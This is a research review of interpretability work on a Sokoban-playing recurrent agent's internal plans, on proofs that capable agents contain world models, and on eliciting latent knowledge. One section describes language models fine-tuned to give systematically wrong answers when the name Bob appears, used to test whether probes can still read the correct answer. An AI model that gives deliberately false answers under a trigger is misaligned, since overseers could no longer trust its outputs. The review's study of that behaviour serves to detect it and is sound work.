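Leela's network learned chess from the output of a search program, so its look-ahead could be a compressed copy of that search. The Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a model-free agent that plays the puzzle game Sokoban, learned only from reward, with no search program to imitate. Researchers have still found plans in its activations that extend dozens of moves ahead, and they have worked out much of how the network builds them.

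### The puzzle and the agent

In Sokoban, the player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto targets. Walking into a box pushes it one square further, unless a wall or another box is in the way. The player can't pull, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Each level in these experiments has four boxes and four targets in an 8-by-8 area. The agent earns 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box it pushes onto a target. It loses 1 point for pushing a box off a target and a small amount for every move.

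Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, introduced the DRC. It is a recurrent network, which means that it carries a memory from one move to the next. The memory has the same layout as the board, with a set of numbers for each square. Each layer updates a square from that square and its neighbours, and it uses the same weights everywhere on the board. The main version has three layers and runs all of them three times before each move. If $s_{t-1}$ is the memory after the last move, $i_t$ the encoded board and $f$ one pass through the three layers, then

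$$s_t = f(f(f(s_{t-1}, i_t), i_t), i_t).$$

An output head turns the result into a probability for each move and an estimate of future reward. Training adjusts the weights to raise the reward and make this estimate accurate. No part of the loss compares the memory with a future board.

After a billion training steps, the DRC agent solved 99% of test levels. A large network without recurrence solved 96%, and I2A, which plans with a learned model of its environment, solved 84%. The DRC agent also solved levels with seven boxes almost as often as levels with four, although it had trained only on four. When Guez and colleagues made it stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, it solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels.

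They took these results as signs of planning, which they defined by an agent's behavior rather than its internal workings. But an agent with many good heuristics might also generalize well and benefit from extra time.

### Plans as marks on squares

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the plan itself. They guessed that a network whose memory is laid out like the board would store its plan square by square, and they defined two concepts to test this:

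- the direction from which the agent will next enter a square, or "never" if it won't enter it again;
- the direction in which the agent will next push a box off a square, or "never" if it won't push one off it again.

The labels depend on what the agent goes on to do, so the researchers assigned them after it had finished each level. They trained linear probes to predict the labels from the 32 numbers that one layer stores for a square. They scored the probes with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. For the four directions of box pushes, probes on the second layer scored 0.91 to 0.93. Probes on the raw input for the same square scored 0 for three directions and 0.31 for the fourth.

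That baseline is very weak, because a probe that sees only one square can't tell where the targets are. When the probes also saw the eight surrounding squares, the baseline rose to between 0.40 and 0.42, and the probes on activations rose only to 0.93 or 0.94. The network evidently gathers information from across the board and stores the result at the square it concerns. Probes on activations scored lower for the directions of the agent's own movements, at 0.80 to 0.84 from a single square in the third layer.

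Bush and colleagues also tested whether the network stores its plan as a list of actions, such as "left, left, up, right". They trained linear probes to predict, from a whole layer's memory, the action the agent would take one to ten moves later. These probes did only slightly better than probes trained on the raw board. The plan is therefore more like a map marked with arrows than a list. It shows what will happen next at each square, but not always which arrow the agent will follow first.

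To test whether the plan improves with more computation, the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, which gave the network 15 extra passes. They decoded the plan after every pass and found that it matched the agent's later actions more accurately over the 15 passes. Pictures of the decoded plans show arrows spreading out from boxes and back from targets, and sometimes a new route replacing one that a wall blocks. The pictures are selected examples, but later work on the network's weights supports what they show.

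### Forcing a longer route

To test causation, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally takes the short one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the memory at squares on the short route, and its direction for entering the long route at the start of that route. In one set of levels the agent had to walk one of the routes, and in the other it had to push a box along one. Each set had 200 levels, made by rotating and reflecting 25 designs. An edit counted as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

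| Route and edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, probe directions | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random directions | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, probe directions | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random directions | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Edits using random vectors changed the agent's route surprisingly often, though their success rate varied greatly between vectors. Perhaps almost any persistent disturbance along the short route can send the agent along the long one. Edits using the probe directions still succeeded far more often, and after them the decoded plan for the rest of the level also followed the long route.

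Edits could also help the agent solve levels. In another set of levels, a box stands next to a target at the mouth of a corridor, and another box and target are at the far end. Pushing the near box straight onto its target blocks the corridor. The agent solved none of these 200 levels without extra thinking time and most of them with it. Adding the mark for "the agent will enter the corridor" in a suitable layer let the agent solve many levels without the extra time, which a general disturbance would be unlikely to do.

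### Fifty moves ahead, and pacing

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own DRC and used similar probes on much harder levels. Their probe for box pushes predicted over 90% of pushes 50 steps ahead. This figure excludes the first five steps of each level, when the plan is still forming.

Their edits were also more precise. If $h$ is the activation vector and $p$ the probe's vector for the desired direction, the edited vector is

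$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\|p\|^2}\max(0,\ \alpha - h \cdot p),$$

which is the smallest change that raises the probe's score to a chosen level $\alpha$. They also set the scores for the other directions to zero. On hard levels, this changed the direction of a push as intended in 49.3% of cases. If they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success for any of them, the figure was 82.5%. Edits to the agent's own movements worked far less well, at 7.1% and 20.7%.

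This study also offers an explanation of why thinking time helps. The agent solved some levels only when it had six extra steps to think. Without those steps, it pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early, before its plan was long enough to show that the push would block something.

The agent sometimes gains extra time to plan by walking in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. The researchers call this pacing and recorded 13,702 such cycles on medium-difficulty levels, most of which began in the first five steps. Plans at the start of a cycle were worse than plans at the same point in other levels (an F1 of 51% against 68%), and they improved faster per step during the cycle. When the researchers forced the agent to take six thinking steps at the start of a level, about 75% of the early cycles disappeared.

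Taufeeque and colleagues also made the agent stand still just before it would have started a cycle, for as many steps as the cycle would have taken. In at least 60% of levels, it then followed the same path as in the original run for 30 steps or more. This is good evidence that the walking itself did nothing and that the network was using the time to compute. They acknowledge that some cycles are probably accidents.

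### How the network extends a path

A probe can find a plan without revealing how the network made it. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined the weights of the same network. Each of its three layers stores 32 numbers per square, so the memory consists of 96 grids, called channels. The researchers inspected all of them and found that 59, which they call path channels, carry parts of a plan. In a channel for pushing boxes right, for example, a high value at a square means that a box on that square will go right. One can therefore read the plan directly from these channels, without a probe.

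Some path channels cover roughly the next 10 steps, and others cover the period after that. The network needs both when two boxes will cross the same square in different directions. It stores the later push in a long-term channel, then moves it to a short-term one once the agent has made the earlier push.

The network builds paths with kernels, the small grids of weights that a convolutional layer applies at every square. It builds them mainly through four processes.

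**Starting a path.** Kernels that read the board place high values on and around boxes, in the directions the boxes might go. High values also appear next to targets, on squares from which a push would lead to the target.

The agent uses convolution kernels to extend a planned path. If a box will move right from one square, it will arrive at the next square to the right, so one kernel copies the "right" value to that square. A matching kernel extends the path backwards from the target. Other kernels handle turns by passing a value from one direction's channel to another's. These have smaller weights than the kernels for straight movement, so a path continues straight when it can.

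**Stopping and pruning.** Walls and targets add negative values that keep a path from running past them. The extension kernels copy negative values as well as positive ones, so a negative value at a wall spreads back along the path that ran into it and erases its last few steps.

**Competition.** At each square, the short-term channels for different directions subtract from one another, and the strongest wins.

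A simplified update for a single "right" channel puts these together. Let $r(x,y)$ be the value for pushing a box right from column $x$ and row $y$, with rows counted downwards, and let $d(x,y)$ be the value for pushing it down. Leaving out the other two directions and the gates of the recurrent layers, the change in $r$ is roughly

$$a\,[r(x-1,y) + r(x+1,y)] + b\,[d(x,y-1) + d(x+1,y)] - c\,d(x,y) + e(x,y).$$

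The $a$ terms extend straight paths forwards and backwards. The $b$ terms extend them around corners, and $a$ is larger than $b$. The $c$ term represents competition at the square. The $e$ term comes from the board. It is positive near boxes and targets that can start a path, and negative at obstacles.

### One plan on a small grid

The following level is small enough to work through by hand. Walls surround it on all sides, and the agent starts at A1.

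| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | floor | floor | wall | wall |
| 2 | floor | box | floor | floor |
| 3 | floor | floor | wall | wall |
| 4 | floor | floor | floor | target |

The solution is to push the box down twice to B4, walk round to A4 and push it right twice. Pushing the box right from B2 would be a mistake, because the agent could never get behind it to push it back. The next table follows the simplified rules, with each path growing or shrinking by one square per round.

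| Round | "Down" channel | "Right" channel | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B2 | B2, C4 | The box starts two paths and the target starts one |
| 2 | B2, B3 | B2, C2, B4, C4 | All three paths grow by one square |
| 3 | B2, B3 | B2, C2, D2, B4, C4 | The upper path reaches the outer wall |
| 4 | B2, B3 | B2, C2, B4, C4 | A negative value from the wall erases D2 |
| 5 | B2, B3 | B2, B4, C4 | The negative value spreads back and erases C2 |
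| 6 | B2, B3 | B4, C4 | "Down" wins at B2 |

The two correct halves meet in the second round, because a box pushed down from B3 arrives at B4, where the path from the target begins. From then on, the turn kernels strengthen both halves. They don't strengthen the plan to push the box right, which also receives negative values from the wall. By the sixth round, the channels contain a single route from B2 to the target.

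Other channels then turn this route into a move. The agent-path channels copy the box's path, shifted by one square, because the agent has to stand, for example, above a box to push it down. They also compute a path to that square. A few more channels pick out the value at the agent's current position and copy it across the whole grid, and the output head reads the next move from these copies.

The real network has several channels for each direction, spread over three layers, so a path can grow by several squares before the agent makes a single move. Paths also strengthen and fade gradually, and several boxes compete for the same squares.

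### Testing the explanation

To test the classification of channels, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what a channel had carried over from the previous step and let the network recompute the channel from the current board. This removes stored plans but keeps the activations close to their normal range. Erasing the 59 path channels lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still lowered it by 41.3%, so the difference isn't only because the path group is larger. The channels outside the path group still matter somewhat, so the division isn't perfect.

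They also edited channels to make the agent take a different action, and compared the results with those from the 2024 study's probes.

| What the edit changes | Success |
|---|---|
| Next action, spread over the grid | 99.7% |
| Next action, at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box and agent path channels together | 88.1% |
| Box path channels | 86.3% |
| Agent path channels | 53.2% |
| Probe for box pushes | 82.5% |
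| Probe for the agent's moves | 20.7% |

The first two rows have near-perfect scores, but their channels hold little except the agent's next move. The evidence about plans is in the rows for path channels. Editing the agent's path worked only about half the time, partly because those channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the researchers didn't filter out the other cases. Direct edits worked better than the probes for both boxes and the agent. The researchers think this is because the probes also put weight on channels that merely correlate with the plan, as Tiwari and colleagues found for a truth probe in a language model.

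The researchers tested pruning separately. In one large level, a path growing back from the target hit a wall, and the network backed up and found another way. When the researchers made the negative values near that wall positive, the network drew its path straight through the wall. Across 512 levels, they made the same change wherever a planned step had lost more than half its strength next to a negative value. The step survived in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones. Negative values in short-term channels also come from competition between directions, which may explain their lower survival rate.

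The studies disagree about whether to call this a search. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found no plans held side by side and no estimate of each plan's quality, and they concluded with low confidence that the network doesn't search. The 2025 study finds competing paths in the memory at the same time, as Bush and colleagues had suggested from their pictures. It also likens a path's strength to a value, since obstacles lower it, targets raise it, and the network selects the strongest path.

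Another experiment shows that this value is crude. The researchers started the network with two half-finished routes in its memory, one that would take 13 moves and one that would take 7. Each was two squares short of the target, and the network chose the longer route. When they left the longer route three squares short instead, it chose the shorter one. A path's strength apparently reflects how soon and how strongly its ends connect, rather than how many moves it will take. Normally this still favours short routes, because they connect sooner.

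The researchers can't yet explain how the agent decides when to switch between boxes, or why a small, seemingly irrelevant change to a level sometimes changes its plan.

### Other networks and other games

The mechanism recurs across training runs. Taufeeque and colleagues trained four more copies of the agent from different random starts and found path channels and extension kernels in all of them, and competition between directions in most. They labeled the channels using an automatic method that agreed only moderately well with their manual labels.

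There is less evidence for other architectures. Bush and colleagues found similar plans, and could steer the agent by editing them, in a DRC with one layer and nine passes per move and in one with nine layers and a single pass, which is close to an ordinary recurrent network. They also tested a network of 24 blocks with no memory. Probes for box pushes improved up to about the tenth block and probes for the agent's moves up to about the sixteenth, which may mean that the network plans the boxes' movements first. Edits to this network worked best in the first block, where the probes were less accurate. Nobody has traced its weights in the same way, so its algorithm may be different.

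All of these agents played Sokoban, which suits a network whose memory is laid out like a board. Bush and colleagues tried only one other game, a small version of Pac-Man. A probe for the agent's next entry into each square found little. Limiting the probe to the next 16 moves improved its scores, but they were still fairly low, and the researchers suspect that the concepts they probed for only correlate with those the agent uses. They call these results very preliminary.

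*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) extends the approach to language models. It trains a decoder to recover an agent's entire plan from its activations, before and after the model reasons in text. The decoder predicts all the actions at once, so it can't do some of the planning itself by using its earlier predictions to work out later ones. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) breaks the Sokoban findings into separate claims, such as that the representations cover several future steps and that partial plans grow in parallel. This list would make it easier to check which findings hold in a new agent.

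### Reading a plan and querying a forecast

The DRC's plan is readable and the network uses it, but the plan is about what the agent will do. A probe for where a box will go next accurately forecasts the world in Sokoban only because boxes go where the agent pushes them and nothing else on the board moves. The robber in the SmartVault and the ghosts in Pac-Man act on their own, and the Pac-Man probes covered the agent's path but not the ghosts'.

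The DRC has also learned part of a transition model, a rule that gives the next state from the current state and an action. Its extension kernels encode how each push moves a box. The DRC learned this from reward alone, and the kernels apply at every square, even on boards larger than any in training. Multiplying the weights that update its memory by 1.2 let the DRC solve one 40-by-40 level that it otherwise failed.

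However, that knowledge is in the weights, and the kind of reporter ARC describes reads activations. Unlike MuZero's dynamics function, the DRC's kernels don't take an action as input. They extend whatever paths are growing at the time, so they output a longer path, not a new board.

Suppose an engineer asks what would happen if the agent in the small grid above pushed the box right. The correct answer is that the box would be stuck in the corridor and the level lost. For a few rounds, the path channels contain the beginning of that route and then its removal, but by the sixth round no trace of it is left. A reporter that read the channels then could truthfully answer that the agent will push the box down, but it would have no information for working out what pushing right would lead to. Reading earlier passes would help only a little, since the erased marks would show that the route had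 failed to reach the target, not that the box could never come back.

An experimenter can try to pose the question by editing the agent's memory. When Bush and colleagues marked the start of the long route, the network filled in the rest, which amounts to an answer to "how would you continue if you went this way?" But in those levels the long route also led to a solution. On ordinary hard levels, the 2024 study found that edits tended to change a box's direction only when the new push didn't lead to an obvious dead end, and that the agent usually dropped the inferior plan for a better one once the editing stopped. Editing the memory therefore works worst for asking about harmful actions.

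A better test would train a probe to predict, from the agent's activations, whether the level could still be solved after a specific push that the agent isn't going to make. A solver could supply the labels for small levels. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) takes a step in this direction with language models fine-tuned to write plans. Linear probes on their activations can predict whether an action is valid, and are more accurate in the middle and upper layers than in the lower ones. Validity depends on the action and the state rather than on what the model will choose, but it only covers whether the action is possible. A forecast would also have to include what the action leads to.

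## Recovering a predictor from an agent's choices

The DRC has only one goal, and its activations hold little about pushes it has rejected. If an agent accepts many different goals, an experimenter can infer what it knows from how its choices change with the goal, without examining its activations. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that this works for any agent that is competent at a wide enough range of multi-step goals. They define a world model as the transition probabilities $P_{ss'}(a)$, each the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$.

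### The assumptions and the error bound

The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Its transition probabilities don't change over time, and every state can be reached from every other. The agent observes the full state.

The agent is a deterministic policy that takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action. A goal is one chain of steps or several chains joined by "or", and its depth is the number of steps in the longest chain. A step can require the agent to be in a certain state or take a certain action, either now, next or eventually. The agent has a failure rate $\delta$ if, for every goal up to depth $n$, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible. With $\delta = 0.2$, it must succeed at least 48% of the time at a goal that an optimal agent achieves 60% of the time.

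Write $p$ for one of the transition probabilities. From the policy of such an agent, Richens and colleagues compute an estimate $\hat p$ whose error is limited by

$$|\hat p - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2}{n-1}\cdot\frac{p(1-p)}{1-\delta}}.$$

Quadrupling $n-1$ halves the bound. An agent with a failure rate of 0.9 needs about ten times the depth of a perfect agent to reach the same bound. Still, long enough goals make the estimate arbitrarily accurate for any failure rate below 1. When $\delta$ is small and $n$ is large, the error shrinks faster, roughly as $\delta/\sqrt{n}$ plus $1/n$.

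### Finding the switch

Suppose a robot can push a jammed door, which opens with probability 0.3 on each push and then closes again. The experimenter gives the robot a goal it can meet in two ways. It can press a left button and then have the door open at most $k$ times in 100 pushes, or press a right button and then have the door open more than $k$ times. The button it presses first shows which option it has chosen.

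After pressing a button, the robot can only keep returning to the door and pushing, so it can't influence the number of openings $X$. $X$ follows a binomial distribution, which gives the best possible chance of success for each option.

| $k$ | At most $k$ openings | More than $k$ openings | Better button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.163 | 0.837 | right |
| 29 | 0.462 | 0.538 | right |
| 30 | 0.549 | 0.451 | left |
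| 35 | 0.884 | 0.116 | left |

As the experimenter raises $k$ from 0, an optimal robot switches from right to left at $k = 30$. Dividing 30 by the 100 pushes gives an estimated probability of 0.30. An optimal robot switches at 30 only if the true probability is between about 0.296 and 0.306.

An imperfect robot can switch only slightly too early or too late. With a failure rate of 0.2, it can choose the worse option only if that option's chance is at least 80% of the better one's, which is true only at $k = 29$ and $k = 30$. The next table gives the possible switching points and the theorem's bound for several failure rates. A hundred pushes correspond to a goal of depth 201, because each push takes two steps and the button takes one.

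| Failure rate $\delta$ | Possible switching points | Bound on the error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 0.046 |
| 0.2 | 29 to 31 | 0.051 |
| 0.5 | 28 to 32 | 0.065 |
| 0.9 | 24 to 36 | 0.145 |

Even a robot that fails very often reveals a good deal, because for most values of $k$ one of the options is nearly hopeless.

The method works poorly for rare outcomes. If the door opened on less than about 0.7% of pushes, 100 pushes would more likely than not produce no openings, so an optimal robot would choose the left button even at $k = 0$ and the estimate would be zero. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with limited depth need not learn unlikely transitions. Some events that a vault's owners worry about could be that rare.

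### Why one-step goals reveal nothing

Richens and colleagues also prove that the result fails for agents that optimize only the next step. Such an agent has to know which action is most likely to lead straight to a desired state, but not how likely that is. Suppose two buttons are equally likely to open a door. Pressing either one is optimal whether the probability is 0.01 or 0.99, so the agent's choices don't constrain the probability. The longer goals can be used to estimate it because they compare how often an outcome occurs with how often it doesn't over many tries.

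### The experiments

Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained ten agents on each amount of data, which ranged from 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour.

For goals of depth 10, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.171 with the least data to 0.066 with the most. At depth 50 it fell from 0.157 to 0.034, and at depth 600 from 0.155 to 0.031. Increasing the depth beyond 50 hardly helped, so most of the remaining error probably came from what the agents had failed to learn. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which makes the theorem's bound useless for these agents. The procedure still worked because their average failure rate was low.

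These model-based agents each used an explicit table of estimated transition probabilities to choose between the options. The recovery procedure had no access to the table, but the experiment mainly shows that the procedure can recover a model the researchers knew was there. It doesn't test the more surprising claim that a capable model-free agent must also have learned such a model.

### Agents that cope with a changed environment

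In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) had earlier varied the environment instead of the goal. They proved that an agent must have learned a causal model of how the data arise if it keeps solving a decision task through a large enough set of changes to its environment.

This requires more knowledge than the 2025 theorem does. Suppose an alarm and a lamp always come on in the same time step. The transition probabilities are the same whether the alarm turns on the lamp or the lamp turns on the alarm, and an agent pursuing goals in that building doesn't need to know which, unless it has to keep working after someone cuts the alarm's wire. Tampering with a camera is a change of this kind, because it breaks the usual link between the diamond and its image. However, the theorem applies only to agents that already perform well after such changes.

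Richens and colleagues use the 2024 result to criticize experiments that edit networks. They argue that these experiments rely on the assumption that an agent will respond sensibly to interventions, which is nearly the same as assuming that it has a causal model. But the Othello experiments measured whether the network's moves matched the edited board, so the sensible response was a finding rather than an assumption.

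### Simpler goals and less reliable agents

The goals in the original proof are enormous when written out. "Exactly 30 openings in 100 pushes" stands for about $3 \times 10^{25}$ different orders of success and failure, joined by "or". *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) uses only two chains per goal, one of repeated successes and one of repeated failures. For the jammed door, ten openings in a row are less likely than 33 failures in a row but more likely than 34, so the probability that a push opens the door is between 0.299 and 0.303. Cifuentes proves that the error shrinks roughly as $\log n / n$. But each of these chains succeeds only five to eight times in a million, so an agent would have little chance to learn the right choice from experience.

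Cifuentes also extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random, provided their failure rate is below one half. This limit is needed because an agent that picked a button by tossing a coin would always have at least half the best chance of success, but its choices would reveal nothing.

In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) replaces the limit on failure for every goal with a limit on the average failure rate. This is more realistic because the agents in the experiments all failed completely at some goals. It gives a weaker bound, which includes a term that is proportional to the average failure rate and does not shrink with longer goals. Nayebi also proves that even perfect transition probabilities are generally not enough to determine what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Suppose the diamond survives half the time whether or not the door is locked.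 If it is stolen through an unlocked door, these probabilities don't determine whether locking the door would have saved it.

### Facts the agent cannot observe

The 2025 proof requires the agent to observe the full state. The theorem could apply to an agent whose sensors showed that a camera had been rigged, even if people had missed it. But the SmartVault's predictor would have to infer the tampering from the footage, and Richens and colleagues say it is unclear what an agent in that position would have to learn about hidden variables.

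Cifuentes extends the theorem to such agents and shows that their choices reveal the true transition probabilities even if every state looks the same to them. Suppose the robot at the jammed door is blindfolded. The goal has no time limit, so after pressing a button the robot can move at random and will eventually have pushed the door 100 times, though it may never find out whether it achieved the goal. Only the choice of button requires knowledge, and that choice still switches at 30.

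This depends on stating the goals in terms of true states. Training or testing an agent on "keep the real diamond in the room" would require labels that ELK's trainers lack in the hard cases. Cifuentes points out that if the goals concern observations instead, an optimal agent may not need to know the underlying probabilities.

Nayebi's theorems for partly observed environments use goals of this second kind. The agent bets on whether a sequence of actions will produce a certain set of observations, and the environment then carries out those actions regardless of the agent's preference. A yes-or-no bet shows only whether the probability is above one half, so Nayebi has the agent choose between the bet and lotteries with known chances of winning. If the probability is 0.73 and ten lotteries have chances of 0.05, 0.15, ..., 0.95, an optimal agent prefers the bet to the first seven, which gives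 an estimate of 0.7. With $K$ lotteries and an average failure rate of $\bar\delta$, the mean squared error is at most $2\bar\delta + 1/(4K^2)$.

This method recovers only a forecast of future observations, because different hidden processes can produce the same observations. In *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, Goyal and Yadav likewise recover the dynamics of observations, for agents that an experimenter can repeatedly return to an earlier situation. Applied to the SmartVault, these methods would yield a prediction of the footage, and the designers already have one.

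One of Nayebi's results directly concerns the agent's memory. Suppose two histories end with the same observation, but a certain bet has a 90% chance of winning after one and a 10% chance after the other. An agent whose memory is identical after both must bet the same way, so it wins half the time on average when it could have won 90% of the time. An agent with a low failure rate must therefore be in different memory states after such histories. Its memory need not distinguish a real diamond from a fake if none of the bets depends on the difference.

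### What this gives a reporter

The goals in the 2025 theorem can require any action in any state, including actions the agent would normally avoid, so a competent agent must know what those actions lead to. MuZero's model was least accurate for the actions its policy rejected, but MuZero never had to pursue goals that required them.

Another reason the theorem excludes many harmful actions is that it assumes the agent can always return to where it started and try again. In Sokoban, a box pushed into a corner never comes out, and a stolen diamond may never return to its vault. The switching procedure can't count how often an irreversible loss happens in 100 tries if the first loss ends the experiment.

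The procedure also doesn't locate anything inside the agent. A table that listed the best first action for every goal would satisfy the theorem, and an experimenter could recover the value 0.30 from it even though no entry represents that number. Richens and colleagues say they prove only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. They add that the activations must encode it too, since the policy is a function of the activations. But in any single run, the activations only have to determine one choice, such as left or right at $k = 29$. The experimenter gets the probability by comparing runs with different values of $k$, so a reporter that read the activations from one run might not find it.

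The estimates also depend on the agent pursuing the goals it receives. If the robot switched at 10 because it had some other aim, the procedure would return 0.10, and the experimenter would need to check real outcomes to discover the error. Richens and colleagues offer a variant that assumes the agent acts almost optimally according to its own model, and recovers that model even if it is wrong. This is closer to what is needed for ELK, but the agent must still pursue the stated goal.

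An agent must also interpret the goal as its trainers do. Suppose an agent takes "the diamond is in the room" to mean that the diamond appears on camera. Its choices would switch at the same values of $k$ as a correct agent's wherever the footage is accurate. But if someone tampered with the footage, the recovered probabilities would describe the footage rather than the diamond. The theorem avoids this ambiguity only by assuming that the agent succeeds at goals about the true state. A human simulator differs from a direct translator in the same way.

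## Training a reader to answer questions from activations

None of the board-game experiments could distinguish a direct translator from a human simulator. In Othello the moves determine the board, so a person with the list of moves can replay the game and label every tile correctly. A probe that had learned to predict a careful human's beliefs would therefore score the same 99.6% on Othello-GPT as one that had learned to read the network's own board.

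A test that discriminates needs facts that the model uses, that the training data's labellers would get wrong, and that the experimenters can check another way. In practice, experimenters know all the answers and withhold some from the reporter's training.

Othello could be adapted to do this. The experiment would simulate evaluators who don't know that discs change colour, and so believe that each disc still belongs to whoever placed it. An experimenter could train a probe only on discs that nobody has captured yet, where this belief is true, and test it on captured ones. The probe would output a disc's current owner if it had learned to read the network's representation of the board, or the original owner if it had learned to read the network's record of placements.

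### Models that give Bob the wrong answer

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built a test of this kind. They fine-tuned eight language models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 sets of two-choice questions. They trained the models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it contained Bob. On addition questions, for example, Bob's mistake is to raise the first digit of the sum by one. The sum of 31 and 46 is 77, so the model should label "31 + 46 = 87" false when the prompt contains Alice and true when it contains Bob.

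Each dataset also has a measure of difficulty, which for addition is the size of the smaller number. In the main test, the researchers trained a linear probe on the easiest quarter of the questions, with Alice in the prompt, and applied it to the hardest quarter with Bob in the prompt. The correct answer and the model's output agree throughout the training data, so the probe could learn to read either one, but they often differ on Bob's questions.

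The researchers scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random true case above a random false one. The share of the gap that a probe recovers is

$$\frac{A_{\text{probe}} - A_{\text{floor}}}{A_{\text{ceiling}} - A_{\text{floor}}}.$$

The floor, 0.53, comes from a probe trained to predict Bob's mistaken answers, and the ceiling, 0.87, comes from one trained on correct labels with Alice in the prompt. The best probe reached 0.79, recovering about three quarters of the gap between them. When the questions were no harder than the training ones, the best probe recovered 89% of the gap.

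| Probe | Share recovered on Bob's hard questions |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 75% |
| Difference in means on contrast pairs | 72% |
| Difference in means | 69% |
| Logistic regression | 68% |
| Contrast-consistent search, trained on Alice's easy questions | 54% |
| Contrast-consistent search, trained on all questions | 15% |

A contrast pair is two copies of a question, one followed by each of the two possible answers, and the probe receives the activations for both. The difference-in-means probe's direction is the average activation for true cases minus the average for false ones.

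Probes on the middle layers tended to keep giving the correct answer when the name changed to Bob, but some probes on later layers switched to predicting the model's output. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer whose probe did nearly as well on the training distribution as the best layer's probe. This rule works without labels for hard questions.

This is the best evidence so far that a reporter trained on easy, honest cases can stay accurate on hard cases where the output is wrong. But the fine-tuning used correct labels for Alice's questions, which strongly rewarded representing the correct answer in a convenient form, and a real predictor's training may not do this. Another limitation is that the wrong alternative in this test is the model's own output. If Bob stands for a human evaluator who makes mistakes, a probe for "what Bob would say" is a human simulator, but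 the probes in the main test were never trained on Bob's mistakes.

In another experiment, Mallen and colleagues trained probes on Bob's mistaken labels and tested them with Alice in the prompt. These probes didn't follow the model's output either. The models apparently represent Bob's answer even when they are about to give Alice's correct one, and the training labels determine which answer the probe finds. In ELK's hard cases, the labels would contain mistakes like Bob's, so a probe trained on them might find the mistaken answer.

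Instead of answering questions, a reporter might be able to do the easier task of warning people that a model's output is unreliable. The researchers collected the probes' outputs at every layer, fitted a normal distribution to them on Alice's easy questions, and measured how far new cases fell from it. The best versions of this detector distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.95. The detector probably responds to the change in the models' behaviour and not only to the unfamiliar name, because it did clearly worse on the three datasets where the models' answers to Bob and Alice differed little.

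Mallen and colleagues also describe an earlier benchmark by Roger and colleagues that resembles the SmartVault more closely. Its models learn to predict several imperfect measurements of an outcome. A reporter trains only on cases where the measurements are accurate, then has to predict the outcome itself in cases where they aren't. The models never learn the true outcome from labels, which makes the test harder and more realistic in that respect.

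### Truth without labels

Since hard cases have no trustworthy labels, one might try to do without labels. Burns and colleagues proposed a method for this in 2022, contrast-consistent search (CCS). It trains a linear probe on pairs of a statement and its negation. If $p^+$ and $p^-$ are the probabilities that the probe gives them, the loss is

$$(p^+ + p^- - 1)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2.$$

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to one, and the second stops the probe from always answering 0.5.

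Truth satisfies these conditions, but so do many other features. A person who believes a statement generally rejects its negation, so a probe for what some person believes would have just as low a loss. In 2023, Farquhar and colleagues proved that arbitrary features can satisfy the conditions, and showed experimentally that unsupervised methods tend to find whichever feature is most prominent.

The results in the table are consistent with that criticism. CCS did far worse when trained on all the questions, the use its designers intended, than when trained only on Alice's easy ones. On Mistral 7B, asking the questions in a mixture of phrasings cut its share of the gap from 67% to about zero. However, when CCS worked well on its training distribution, it usually also worked on Bob's hard questions, whereas probes trained on labels were less predictable.

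### Questions in plain language

Each of these probes answers only the question it was trained on, and the propositional probes described earlier cover only a fixed list of relations. *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) fine-tuned a language model to answer open-ended questions about activations. The method resembles training a model to answer questions about images, with activations in place of the images.

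Each training example consists of activations, a question and an answer. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), another language model writes the question–answer pairs and the prompts that produce the activations. For example, a prompt might tell an assistant to speak like a pirate, and the question might be about the assistant's tone. In some examples, the reporter receives activations only from the user's message or the assistant's reply, so it can't simply read the instruction from the activations at the instruction's own tokens.

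Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, scaled this up. Their reporter is a copy of the target model, the model whose activations it reads, with a small set of additional trained weights. Its prompt contains the number of the layer that the activations came from, a row of placeholder tokens, and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" After the reporter's second layer, the researchers add one activation vector $v_i$ from the target model to the reporter's own activation $h_i$ at each placeholder:

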